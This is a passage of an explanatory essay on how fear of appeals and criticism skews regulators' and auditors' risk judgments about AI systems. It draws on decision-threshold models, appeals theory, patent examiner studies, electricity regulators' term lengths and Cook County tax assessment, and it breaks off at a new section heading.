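# How the threat of being challenged skews regulators' risk judgments about AI systems

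## How a threatened challenge can change a risk judgment

Regulators and auditors of artificial intelligence have to judge how dangerous particular systems are. A regulator may have to decide whether a new model belongs in a legal category that carries extra safety duties, and a private auditor may have to tell a developer, its client, whether a system is fit to release. These are risk judgments, meaning findings about how likely and how serious a harm is, or classifications based on such findings. Regulators and auditors know that others may contest their judgments. A company can sue or file a formal appeal, politicians and journalists can attack an official by name, and a developer can cut off an auditor's access or hire another auditor. Here, a "challenge" means any contest of this kind that burdens or harms the regulator or auditor.

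If one kind of judgment attracts more challenges than the opposite kind, the person judging has a reason to prefer the kind that attracts fewer. The result may be a skew, which is a systematic lean in one direction, unlike the random error in any judgment under uncertainty. Researchers have looked for such skews in patent offices, utility commissions, property tax assessment, drug approval, credit rating and other fields. Nobody appears to have measured one directly in AI regulators, so claims about skew there are mostly inferences from these older fields and from general theory.

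An official may have to decide whether to clear or restrict an AI system when the test results are mixed, the developer wrote most of the documentation, and the experts disagree. The official can err by clearing a dangerous system (a false clearance) or restricting an acceptable one (a false restriction). These errors usually hurt different people, who find out at different times. A developer learns of a restriction the same day and probably has lawyers. The people a false clearance will eventually hurt may not know it for years, if ever. But after a visible disaster, the legislature will want to question the official who signed the clearance. We can't tell from theory alone whether officials fear that questioning more than a challenge from the developer.

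### Four things that can give way

The effects that matter here are mostly anticipatory, meaning that an official's first judgment changes because the official expects a challenge, whether or not one comes. The expectation can change what the official believes, what they report, the decision threshold (the probability of harm above which they restrict a system instead of clearing it), or the length and form of the analysis. It helps to consider these changes separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

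The most troubling possibility is that the threat of a challenge can change what officials believe, and psychologists have some evidence on this. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify their answers to another participant, and were told that this listener was liberal, that the listener was conservative, or nothing about the listener's views. People who knew the listener's views and had not yet committed themselves moved towards those views. People who did not know them thought in a more complex and self-critical way. Once people had committed themselves to a position, they mostly worked to defend it. An official who knows that the developer will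 fight a restriction, and that nobody will fight a clearance, is much like the people who knew their listener's views. An official who has already published a classification is closer to those who had committed themselves.

The parallel is loose because the participants were stating political attitudes in a short session, not estimating probabilities of harm, and people can change a stated position without changing their minds. Tetlock and colleagues allowed that people may shift only in public or may adopt the audience's view as their own.

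When the threat of a challenge changes the risk estimate an official reports but not what the official privately believes, the report is distorted. Suppose the rules require restriction whenever the chance of serious harm exceeds 10 per cent, and the official privately puts it at 15 per cent. The official cannot openly change the legal threshold, but can report 8 per cent and clear the system. Another official with more discretion might honestly report 15 per cent and clear the system anyway, on the ground that this risk is tolerable. The outcome is the same, but the written record makes the first case look like a safe product and the second like a lenient policy.

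There is survey evidence for the honest official with the shifted threshold, though not from risk regulation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, questioned 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knows which option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent to five or more. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, and Artinger and colleagues think they are more likely to understate the habit than to exaggerate it. However, the question covered any bad consequence for the manager, so the figures do not isolate the fear of lawsuits or appeals. Artinger and colleagues identified a team's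 habit of looking for someone to blame as a major cause. *Defensive Administration*, an Italian study of officials who avoid useful decisions for fear of personal loss, examines the same behaviour through the liability insurance available to them.

The threat of a challenge can also change the analysis without changing the belief, the report or the threshold. An official may add pages and procedures mainly to help the decision survive in court, a practice known as litigation-proofing. This takes time and may displace better work.

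### The threshold, with and without challenges

The effect on the threshold is simple enough to write down. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the social cost of a false restriction and H the social cost of a false clearance. Restricting is a mistake only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Clearing is a mistake only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is pH. An official who wants to keep the expected social cost as low as possible restricts when (1 − p)L is less than pH, which rearranges to

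p > L / (L + H).

Now add the official's own troubles. Let R be the personal cost that the official expects from challenges after a restriction, and C the personal cost expected after a clearance. Restricting now costs (1 − p)L + R and clearing costs pH + C, so the official restricts when

p > (L + R − C) / (L + H).

If L = 10 and H = 90, a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false restriction, and the threshold without challenges is 10/100, or 0.10. If restricted companies tend to sue and hardly anyone contests a clearance, say R = 12 and C = 2, the threshold rises to 0.20. The official then clears every system with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, though all of these ought to be restricted. If the pressure is reversed, with R = 2 and C = 8, the threshold falls to 0.04, and the official restricts systems with a 4 to 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, which ought to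 be cleared.

The threshold depends only on the difference between R and C, so an official who faces strong but equal pressure from both sides has the same threshold as one who faces none. With these values of L and H, the official clears everything only when R exceeds C by 90 or more, but C needs to exceed R by just 10 to bring the threshold down to zero, at which point the official restricts anything that carries any risk. When false clearance is much the worse error, a fairly modest extra fear of blame for clearing can therefore produce blanket restriction.

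The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated R or C for an AI regulator. The formula also assumes that the official gives personal and social costs equal weight. If the official gives social costs half that weight, the same pressure moves the threshold twice as far, so R = 12 and C = 2 would put it at 0.30. The formula's most questionable assumption is that a challenge is equally costly whether the judgment was right or wrong.

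### The case for being afraid of review

Fear of challenges gives decision-makers a reason to be accurate if challenges succeed mainly against wrong decisions. Shavell (2006) modeled this argument in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. In the model, an adjudicator, meaning a judge or anyone who decides between parties, prefers a decision other than the socially correct one. Either of two opposing parties can pay to appeal, and the appeal court then imposes the correct decision. Suppose the correct award is 100, an appeal costs each side 15, and the judge prefers to award 60. The claimant would appeal any award below 85, so the judge awards 85 and no one appeals. The threat of appeal has closed most of the gap between 60 and 100 at no expense. Random inspections could also discipline the judge, but someone would have to carry them out and pay for them. Appeals are cheaper because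 they draw on what the parties already know about the mistake, as Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*.

A developer often knows more about its system than the regulator does, and a regulator who expects a well-informed appeal has good reason to reread the evidence. This is a serious objection to any general complaint about litigious companies.

How far the argument applies to risk judgments depends on its assumptions, two of which Shavell relaxed himself. When only one party can appeal, errors in that party's favour go unchecked. If the judge in the example would like to award 160 and only the claimant can appeal, the award is 160. When the appeal court's decision is uncertain, the adjudicator conforms to the decision the court is expected to make, which may not be the correct one. Both conditions seem likely in disputes about the danger of a new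 technology. Courts that lack expertise often defer to the agency, accepting its judgment unless it is clearly unreasonable or unlawful. This deference makes a challenge less likely to succeed, but the agency still has to defend its judgment.

In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A regulator facing a company's lawyers fails at least the second condition. Feess and Sarel describe another worry from the economic literature, that a judge who cares about getting the right result may put in less effort because the appeal court will catch the errors.

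Even challenges that punish only mistakes can move the threshold. Let r be the personal cost to an official of a restriction that turns out to be wrong, and c the cost of a clearance that turns out to be wrong, with no cost at all for correct decisions. The official now restricts when

p > (L + r) / (L + r + H + c).

With L = 10 and H = 90 as before, penalties of r = 10 and c = 90 leave the threshold at 0.10, because they are proportional to the social harms. Equal penalties of 10 for either error raise it to about 0.17, because they encourage the official to be right more often than wrong rather than to avoid the worse mistake. If only wrongful restrictions come to light, so that r = 10 and c = 0, the threshold is about 0.18. Accurate review therefore protects against a skew only if it penalizes both errors roughly in proportion to the harm they do.

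### When the lucky stay silent

Review often catches only one kind of error. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models the effect of this on an official who decides whether to grant a benefit, such as a residence permit or approval for a medical procedure. The official's information is correct with probability q, which is between one half and one. The applicant knows whether they qualify and wants the benefit either way. A superior can investigate cases, at a cost, and penalises the official for any error that is discovered. Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused the benefit but not when they are wrongly granted it.

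Now suppose the official's information points to a refusal. An honest refusal is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if it is wrong there will be a complaint and probably an investigation. Granting the benefit anyway is wrong with the much larger probability q, but nobody will complain, and the superior has to find the mistake in a pile of mostly proper grants. The official will refuse honestly only if

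(1 − q) × (chance of investigation after a complaint) ≤ q × (chance of investigation after a silent grant).

Suppose q is 0.8, and the superior investigates every complaint and one in five of the grants that draw no complaint. This pattern is efficient under one standard assumption about how the costs of investigation grow. An honest refusal then carries a 0.20 chance of a penalty (0.2 × 1), while a knowingly wrong grant carries a 0.16 chance (0.8 × 0.2), so the official gives in. Under the same cost assumption, the official gives in for every value of q below 1, so better information reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it.

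Prendergast's official, unlike the judge in Shavell's basic model, does not know the right answer. Shavell's judge is always safe when deciding correctly, and one-way appeal (a procedure in which only one of the two possible decisions can be appealed) only leaves favourable errors unpunished. Prendergast's official risks being wrong with every honest refusal, and because only refusals draw complaints, even a well-meaning official is pushed towards granting. Risk judgments are uncertain, so Prendergast's model fits them more closely. Patent examiners are in a similar position, since applicants appeal against refusals but never against grants. The economist Clare Leaver has studied a related temptation among electricity regulators.

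In Prendergast's model, the problem arises because people who benefit from an error do not complain about it. If every error drew a complaint, whichever way it went, the official would report honestly and the superior would have no need to distort anything. Complaints themselves do no harm in the model. An earlier paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), found that public feedback improves decisions where the public wants what the superior wants.

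In the 2003 model, a superior who understands officials' temptation to be lenient will counter it by ignoring some legitimate complaints and checking more of the grants that draw no complaint. For q = 0.8, the model's equations imply that the superior investigates about 95 per cent of complaints and 24 per cent of grants that draw none. The superior may also let officials delay until they are more certain. Together, these measures make applicants less likely to get the benefit than they would be under efficient investigation, so the model does not predict that agencies always end up lenient. An agency that looks slow and unresponsive to complaints may be restraining its officials' leniency. In AI regulation, the developer would be the applicant and clearance the benefit, but the model cannot show whether any regulator's managers check unchallenged clearances in this way.

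### Effort where the reviewer can see it

A separate theory addresses the fourth distortion, which is in the analysis itself. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that can improve a regulation through two kinds of work, only one of which its overseer can see. The overseer might be a court or the White House office that reviews American regulations. A court can check that the agency followed the procedures, compiled a detailed record and answered objections, but it is much less able to tell whether the science is sound. It can only uphold the regulation or strike it down.

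An agency that expects to fall short will put more into the visible work. Because each additional hour is more burdensome than the last, it will also cut back on the invisible work. Suppose an agency would choose to spend 50 hours on the record and 50 on technical testing, and that the quality of the rule is the sum of the square roots of the two, about 14.1. If a court demands 80 hours on the record, the agency complies, cuts testing to 30 hours, and produces a rule of quality 14.4. That is better than before, but the same 110 hours divided evenly would have given 14.8. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson proved in general form that when oversight constrains an agency, it raises both total effort and quality, and wastes some of the effort.

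In theory, then, litigation-proofing has some value. But agencies for which the visible work takes too much effort do not regulate at all, sometimes even where dividing their effort differently would have produced a rule that both the agency and the overseer preferred to having none. The veto is also one-sided. Courts can strike down a rule, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that private suits to force an agency to act rarely succeed. When the rule is a restriction, this kind of review adds to R and contributes almost nothing to C.

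### What evidence would show a skew

Bias in a regulator's decisions is hard to distinguish from a run of cases that deserved the same decision. If a regulator clears 95 per cent of systems, it may be biased towards clearing them, or 95 per cent may be safe. Counting challenges does not help much either, since in Shavell's basic model the threat of appeal is enough to change decisions and nobody ever appeals. Accident records are one-sided because they may reveal that an official cleared a dangerous system, but cannot show that a system kept off the market was safe.

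Two kinds of evidence are better. The first is a known true value to compare with the judgment, such as the price a house sells for soon after an assessor has estimated its value. The second is a change in who can challenge a judgment, or in how much a challenge hurts the person who made it, while the cases stay the same.

One such change occurred in the Los Angeles police. After a corruption scandal in an anti-gang unit, the department decided in 1998 to open an internal investigation into every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 the next year, and the number of officers dismissed rose from an average of 13 a year to 60. In November 2002, with the system overloaded, the department quietly let commanders dismiss complaints they thought frivolous. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that the ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40 per cent after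 the 1998 decision and returned to its old level by 2006, after the rule was relaxed. The ratio hardly moved in the parts of the county policed by the Sheriff's Department, which had different rules. Officers called the new style of policing "drive and wave". Suspects could complain effectively, but victims seldom knew enough to show that an officer had failed to investigate. Of the 71 complaints of neglect of duty that the department upheld in the first quarter of 2005, only 9 concerned a failure to investigate.

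The reversal makes this unusually good evidence that officials respond to the threat of complaint by favouring those who can complain. It is weaker evidence of error, because some of the lost arrests may have been bad ones, as Prendergast acknowledges. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an account of his earlier work on the same reforms, reports that shootings by officers fell by 45 per cent in 1998, which was presumably one of the reforms' aims. The response is also not universal. Campbell, who studied a federal investigation of the Seattle police, cites recent work in which oversight did not always reduce police activity. The Los Angeles figures also measure arrests rather than estimates of danger, so they show that officers did less, but not whether anyone came to believe that the suspects were innocent.

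Researchers usually can't compare a regulator's risk judgment about an AI system with the true risk, because nobody can look up the probability that a given model would have caused a disaster. A change in the right to challenge these judgments is a more promising source of evidence, because legislators are still writing the procedures and can alter them. A researcher would need a fair number of comparable judgments from before and after the change, and preferably a neighbouring regulator whose rules did not change.

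## Patent examiners and electricity regulators

The closest examples of such a change come from patents and electricity prices. In 2011 the United States Congress gave outsiders a practical way to contest a granted patent before the patent office's appeal board, which had until then dealt almost entirely with refused applicants. The new procedures opened in late 2012. Between 1976 and 1988, eleven American states shortened the terms of the commissioners who regulate electricity companies. Shorter terms gave the commissioners more reason to worry about their next job, and so about public criticism.

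Patent examiners and electricity commissioners, like regulators of AI systems, have to decide on uncertain evidence whether to let a company have what it wants, and the company usually knows more than they do. An examiner decides whether an invention meets the legal conditions for a patent, and a commission decides whether a company is charging more than its costs justify. Granting a patent or leaving a price alone corresponds to clearing an AI system, though examiners and commissioners do not estimate danger.

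### Only the refused can appeal

To get an American patent, an inventor has to convince an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office that the invention is new, useful, not obvious, and of a kind the law allows to be patented. Wrongly granting a patent can raise prices and keep competitors out of a market, while wrongly refusing one reduces the reward for inventing.

A refused applicant can appeal to the board inside the office and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Before the reform, almost nobody could appeal against a grant. A competitor could dispute a patent if its owner sued, but few patents are ever litigated. Outsiders could also ask the office to re-examine a patent and take part in the proceedings, but this barred them from raising the same arguments later in court. In 2010, the office issued 233,127 patents, and outsiders brought only 28 such cases that were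 not tied to an existing lawsuit. Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, argued that this imbalance in appeal rights could explain why the office granted so many invalid patents and why the law had grown more permissive.

His argument starts by assuming that the court never errs and that examiners sometimes do, mostly in borderline cases. As in Shavell's example of one-way appeal, only the mistakes in the applicant's favour survive, even though the examiners aren't biased towards either outcome.

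Suppose that senior officials dislike appeals, which cost money, and reversals, which hurt their reputations. They can't be sure what the court will do, because it usually sits in panels of three and its judges disagree. Masur cites a count in which individual judges voted in favour of a patent's validity between 33 and 76 per cent of the time. If three of twelve judges would allow a doubtful patent and nine would not, a panel drawn at random has a lenient majority about 13 per cent of the time (28 of the 220 possible panels). Refusing that patent carries a real risk of reversal even though most of the court agrees with the refusal, while granting it carries almost none. The anticipatory effect is that the office protects itself by granting anything a panel might plausibly allow. In the threshold formula, the personal penalty is high for restricting and close to zero for clearing. Masur accepts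 that other pressures stop the office from granting everything.

Finally, appeals can widen the range of inventions that the law allows to be patented. If the patent office refuses only the most doubtful applications, nearly every appeal involves an invention beyond the existing limits. The court usually applies existing precedent when it upholds a refusal, which leaves the law unchanged, but a reversal may create a precedent for a wider range of patents. The office then relaxes its own standard to keep its margin of safety, and the next appeals come from beyond the new limit. The process is slowed because one panel of the court cannot overrule another, though it can make exceptions to an earlier ruling.

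Masur calculated that the court had reversed the office in about 15 per cent of direct appeals since 1982, and in 11.8 per cent between 1997 and 2010. In *Inflation Indicators*, a later reply to critics, he compared these figures with a reversal rate of roughly 20 per cent across all civil cases. He takes the low rate as a sign that the office refuses patents only when it is fairly safe to do so. The low rate could also mean that the office's refusals are accurate, or that the court defers to the office on the facts, as the Supreme Court required in 1999.

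Social Security disability claims, immigration cases, tax disputes and criminal verdicts also have one-way appeals. Masur points out that the other party in most of these is the government. A wrongly granted patent, by contrast, harms competitors who took no part in the proceedings.

### Was it fear of reversal?

Two legal scholars answered Masur in the same year. Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, doubted that successful appeals had loosened the law, though she did not dispute that the office leans towards granting patents. She read all 324 of the court's rulings from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010 on whether an invention deserved a patent. The court had reversed or set aside a refusal by the office in only 25 of them, even counting refusals after a re-examination. Later writers and courts had cited these 25 an average of 70 times each, compared with 149 for all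 324, and she found none that had moved the law far. She also noted that the court's predecessor had heard appeals only from refusals, so on Masur's theory the loosening should have begun long before 1982.

Masur replied that one would expect few reversals if the office is avoiding them. He pointed out that ten of the seventy-odd cases in a leading casebook that Ouellette had consulted were reversals of the office, nearly twice the proportion in her own sample. The older court's judges had all sat together, so no applicant could hope for an unusually friendly panel.

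Ouellette suspected a different cause. When a patent owner sues, the court presumes that the patent is valid, and the other side needs "clear and convincing" evidence to overturn it. If judges take that to mean 75 per cent certainty, the suits with an even chance of success will be those over patents that are about 75 per cent likely to be invalid. When the court upholds one of these patents, examiners may treat the ruling as a guide to what they should grant. The original leniency then loosens the standard for new patents, even if no one appeals against a refusal. Masur thought this might well happen alongside his own mechanism, but he doubted that judges apply the two standards of proof very differently in practice.

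*Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?* (Rai, 2011) argues against the assumption that the patent office fears reversal by the Federal Circuit, since the office repeatedly defended positions after the court had rejected them. The office refused patents on gene sequences, lost in 1993, made its case again and lost again in 1995. It did much the same with software in 1989 and 1994, and on the second occasion senior officials packed the internal appeal panel to ensure a refusal. For several years it also insisted that examiners could rely on common sense to call an invention obvious, although several of the court's panels had already rejected the idea in scathing terms.

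Rai also described pressures towards strictness. Refusing weak applications discourages more of them, which helps an overworked office. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, feared that patents on fragments of genes would obstruct research. After sustained pressure from the agency, the office adopted guidelines that let examiners reject applications for fragments with no known biological function. In nine Supreme Court cases since 1996, the office had signed briefs that disagreed with the Federal Circuit, and its side had won all nine.

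Masur answered that two losses on a subject do not amount to sustained defiance by an office with thousands of examiners, and that the office was already granting many gene and software patents before the second losses. He agreed that pressure from another agency can push the office the other way. Officials who care about their reputations will respond to anyone who can damage those reputations, including other agencies.

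Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because Masur can treat a shortage of reversals as a sign that the patent office is avoiding them and a repeated reversal as an accident. He did make one prediction that could be proved wrong, which is that rules about what deserves a patent should have loosened more than rules that matter only in infringement suits, such as the rule on wilful infringement. Neither he nor Ouellette tested it.

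Fear of appeal is only one possible reason the patent office leans towards granting patents. Examiners earn bonuses for finishing applications, and a grant is the quickest way to finish one. Masur himself cites an unpublished study in which approvals jumped in September, when the office closes its accounts and awards the bonuses. An outside observer can't tell whether an examiner granted a doubtful patent to save time or to avoid an appeal.

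### How examiners respond to a challenge

Comparing the same examiner's decisions before and after a challenge is one way to separate these explanations. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function*, made this comparison using records of more than 3.9 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and disposed of by May 2017. Examiners work in groups of 15 to 20 on similar technology, and the patent office assigns applications within each group randomly or almost randomly. Differences in grant rates within a group therefore reflect the examiners more than the inventions. The average examiner granted about 67 per cent of applications, but rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points.

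Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after the board first reversed one of that examiner's refusals. They adjusted for the month of each decision, the examiner's usual leniency, and the examiner's experience and pay grade, since grant rates tend to rise over a career. After the first reversal, the grant rate rose by nearly 2 percentage points, or about 3 per cent of the average rate. Among the 19 per cent of examiners whom the board reversed at least four times, the grant rate kept rising with each reversal.

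Grant rates seem to have been climbing before the first reversal, so something other than the reversal may have caused the increase. Frakes and Wasserman therefore repeated the analysis, starting from the day an applicant first appealed one of the examiner's refusals. Grant rates did not climb before that filing, but they rose from then on. Many examiners had apparently begun granting more patents while the appeal was still pending.

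Challenges to grants had a much weaker effect. Two years after an outsider first challenged one of an examiner's patents, the examiner's grant rate had fallen by only about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. After 1,200 days it had fallen by about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant. The comparison with appeals against refusals is not quite fair, because Frakes and Wasserman knew only when outsiders had filed challenges, not whether they had won, and had no filings after March 2016. But when the appeal was against a refusal, the filing alone was enough to change examiners' decisions.

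After an appeal against a refusal, the examiner has to go over the decision with senior colleagues and write a brief defending it, but after a challenge to a grant, the examiner has no part in the proceedings and the board does not send them the result. In the 2017 fiscal year, the board decided over 14,000 appeals against refusals and about 1,500 challenges to grants. The median cost of contesting a grant was $250,000 for each side up to the board's hearing, while an appeal against a refusal cost less than $10,000. Although Congress had opened both kinds of decision to challenge, an examiner still had far more reason to think about a challenge when refusing a patent than when granting one.

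### Correction or skew?

Frakes and Wasserman regard their findings as good news, because the board reverses strict examiners more often than lenient ones. The board reversed the refusal in about 1.3 per cent of applications that received a final refusal, and the rate was almost 0.8 percentage points higher for the strictest quarter of examiners than for the most lenient quarter. Since strict examiners are reversed more often per refusal, some of their refusals were probably wrong, and granting more patents brings them closer to their colleagues. This is the kind of improvement we would expect from Shavell's defence of appeals.

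However, a strict examiner who moves towards their colleagues' average may be moving away from the correct standard. Masur and his critics broadly agree that the office as a whole grants too many patents, and if so, the average examiner is already too lenient.

The board reverses lenient examiners too. About 71 per cent of all applications went to an examiner whom the board reversed at some point in their career, and the share was 29 points lower for the most lenient quarter than for the strictest. The strictest quarter must be at or above the average, so the share for the most lenient quarter must be at least 42 per cent. If a reversal also makes lenient examiners more generous, it moves them further from the norm. Frakes and Wasserman do not report whether lenient and strict examiners respond differently.

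The second timing exercise also fits poorly with the benign reading, because it includes appeals that the examiner later won. Losing an appeal teaches an examiner something about the standard, but having to defend a sound refusal mostly teaches them that refusals create work. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners pick up useful signals from the board while a case is pending. That may be true, but they do not separate appeals that examiners won from those they lost.

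A better test would be to check whether the additional patents were valid, for instance by following them into later challenges. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the conclusion that appeals against refusals make examiners more generous, and that challenges to grants make them stricter, but by a smaller amount and more slowly. Some of the extra generosity may be deserved. The study may also miss the largest part of the anticipatory effect, because an examiner who has feared appeals since the first day on the job, and grants patents accordingly, has no earlier period without that fear for comparison.

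### Keeping the company quiet

A regulator may give way to a company that has no formal right of appeal if criticism would do enough damage. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also to impress professional peers and future employers. The economist Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 to describe regulators who pacify companies in the hope of a job in the industry. Legislation had mostly prevented such moves by the time Leaver was writing, so she considered reputation more broadly.

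In the model, an electricity company knows whether its costs are high or low, but the regulator has only an imperfect indication. The regulator ought to be tough and review the company's prices if costs are low, and be generous and leave prices alone if costs are high. The company never wants a review. It announces that it will publicise a review that turns out to be unjustified and keep quiet about any generous decision. Some regulators judge costs better than others, and each knows their own ability, but outsiders have to infer it from what they see.

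Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge costs correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are right 60 per cent of the time. If all of them follow their evidence, an outsider who sees a justified review should put the chance that the regulator is able at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.60. An unjustified review lowers the chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.20. Nobody finds out whether a generous decision was right, so the chance stays at 0.50 after one.

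A less able regulator whose evidence points to low costs can expect a reputation of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.44, from opening a review, and 0.50 from leaving the company alone. An able regulator with the same evidence can expect 0.56 from a review. The less able regulator is therefore tempted to avoid the exposure that the able one welcomes.

The less able regulator still wants to be right, and here opening a review is right 60 per cent of the time and inaction only 40 per cent. With these numbers, a less able regulator who values reputation more than about 3.3 times as much as a good decision will, in equilibrium, sometimes ignore their evidence and not open a review. They don't do this every time, because if less able regulators never opened reviews, opening one would be proof of ability.

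As in Prendergast's model, the distortion arises because only one kind of mistake becomes public. Leaver's regulators would follow their evidence if outsiders also learned the truth about generous decisions, or if they learned the truth about neither kind. The regulator's beliefs stay the same, but the decision threshold shifts. A less able regulator who thinks costs are probably low still leaves prices alone.

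The length of a regulator's term affects how much reputation matters. Regulators enjoy having made a good decision for as long as they remain in office, and enjoy their reputation afterwards. Leaver gives the relative weight of reputation as

1 / [(1 + i)^(T + 1) − 1],

where T is the length of the term in years and i is the interest rate at which the regulator discounts the future. At 5 per cent, the weight is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.5 for a six-year term. If a good decision and a perfect reputation are worth the same per year, the less able regulator in the example sometimes gives in on a four-year term and never does on a six-year one.

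The older theory of regulatory capture, which began with the economist George Stigler, predicts instead that longer terms bring fewer reviews. In that theory, companies buy favourable decisions with bribes or other rewards, and a long term gives a company and a regulator time to build trust, and perhaps to collect material for blackmail. The two theories predict opposite effects, so Leaver could test one against the other.

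### What longer terms did

Leaver's data cover 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Each company answered to a single state commission, whose members usually served for four or six years. The figures here come from the working paper, Leaver (2007). The published abstract of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* reports effects in the same directions.

Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during the period, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. The share of companies facing a new review in these states fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In states that kept long terms throughout, the share fell less, from 57 to 24 per cent. The difference between the two declines is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 15, so it is suggestive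 but far from precise. Leaver also found that in the eleven states that had shortened terms since 1976, the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points around the time of the cut.

She then used all 39 states and adjusted for the companies' costs, profits and size, other features of the commissions, and state politics. Lengthening a commissioner's term from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in a company's chance of facing a review in a given year. The rise was about 12 points for companies whose operating costs had recently fallen most sharply, and there was no effect for those whose costs had risen most. A review is most likely to be justified after costs have fallen, so this is the pattern one would expect if commissioners on short terms were passing up justified reviews.

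An extra year in office was also associated with a reduction in household prices of 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Leaver converts into a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. This assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which is more typical of an American home, the saving is less than $7.

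Leaver rejects capture as the explanation because none of her estimates showed longer terms reducing the number of reviews. She doesn't rule out bribery. Companies may be able to both threaten and reward a commissioner, and may have found threats more useful under the rules of the time. She warns against reading the results as a case for appointing commissioners for life.

The records do not consistently show who requested a review, and companies also request them, usually to raise their prices. But Leaver found that household prices were lower with longer terms. This makes it unlikely that longer terms merely encouraged companies to request more reviews, which should have pushed prices up.

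Most of the evidence comes from comparing different states, because few states changed the length of their regulators' terms. States with long terms may differ from the others in ways that the adjustments miss. When Leaver compared each company only with itself over time, the estimated effect on prices was similar but less certain. In the simplest version of that comparison, she could no longer show that term length mattered more when costs were falling, but she could with a more elaborate method.

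Experience is the most serious rival explanation. Commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job, and may open more reviews because they know how to. Leaver argues against this by pointing out that when states cut terms, reviews dropped at once instead of declining gradually as experienced commissioners left. The extra effect of falling costs also became stronger when she added a rough measure of how many reviews a commission had recently handled. To settle the matter, she would have needed to follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office.

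This doesn't show that the additional reviews were correct. Lower bills are good for households, but a commission can set prices too low for a company to cover its costs. Leaver had no independent measure of the right price, only the argument that reviews are more likely to be justified when costs have fallen.

She also applied the model, without data, to central banks that supervise commercial banks. A supervisor has to decide whether a bank is weak enough to need more capital, which is a true risk judgment. The bank knows its condition better than the supervisor does. It will protest if the supervisor wrongly demands more capital, but has no reason to speak up if the supervisor wrongly leaves it alone.

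## Property tax assessment in Cook County

Assessed home values can be compared with sale prices, an independent check that Leaver lacked for electricity prices. Assessors estimate value rather than risk, but their incentives resemble a regulator's. Owners appeal when their valuations are too high, but only the occasional school district or other taxing body objects when they are too low.

The usual measure of an assessment's accuracy is the assessment ratio, the official valuation divided by the sale price. A property tax is supposed to be proportional to value, so the ratio should be the same for all similar properties in a tax district. Assessments are regressive when the ratio falls as prices rise, because owners of cheaper homes then pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. *Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) found that regressive assessments are typical in data on millions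 of American home sales. Researchers have studied this pattern most closely in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and has about 1.8 million properties.

### Two houses

Suppose a town has two houses, worth $100,000 and $400,000, and needs to raise $10,000. If the assessor values both correctly, the tax rate is 2 per cent and the owners pay $2,000 and $8,000. The owner of the more expensive house then appeals and gets the valuation cut by 15 per cent, to $340,000. The town still needs $10,000, so the rate rises to about 2.27 per cent. The more expensive house now owes $7,727 and the cheaper one $2,273, so the cheaper house's tax has risen by almost 14 per cent even though its valuation was correct. The assessment ratios are now 0.85 for the more expensive house and 1.00 for the cheaper one, which makes the assessments regressive.

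Suppose the assessor is tired of arguing with this owner and values the more expensive house at $340,000 from the start. Nobody appeals, and the ratios and tax bills are the same. This anticipatory effect would not appear in the appeal records, so a researcher would have to compare the assessor's first valuation with the sale price to find it. An assessor could also do the opposite and value the house at about $470,000, expecting a 15 per cent cut. The first valuation would then be too high, but the cut would make the final one correct.

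### The route of an appeal

The Cook County Assessor, an elected official, revalues a third of the county each year, taking Chicago, the northern suburbs and the southern suburbs in turn. The office mails its new valuations, and owners have a month to ask it to reconsider. After the office certifies the revised figures, owners have another month to appeal to the Board of Review, a separate body with three elected commissioners, whether or not they went to the Assessor first. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a state appeal board or the circuit court, where cases can take years.

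A reduction normally lasts until the next revaluation, so an appeal is worth most in a revaluation year. The county treasurer, Pappas (2025), explains in *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* that in other years the assessor's office generally mails out the previous year's final figure, which already includes any reduction won on appeal. Researchers who want to know the assessor's judgment before any appeal therefore need the figures mailed in revaluation years.

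### What appeals change

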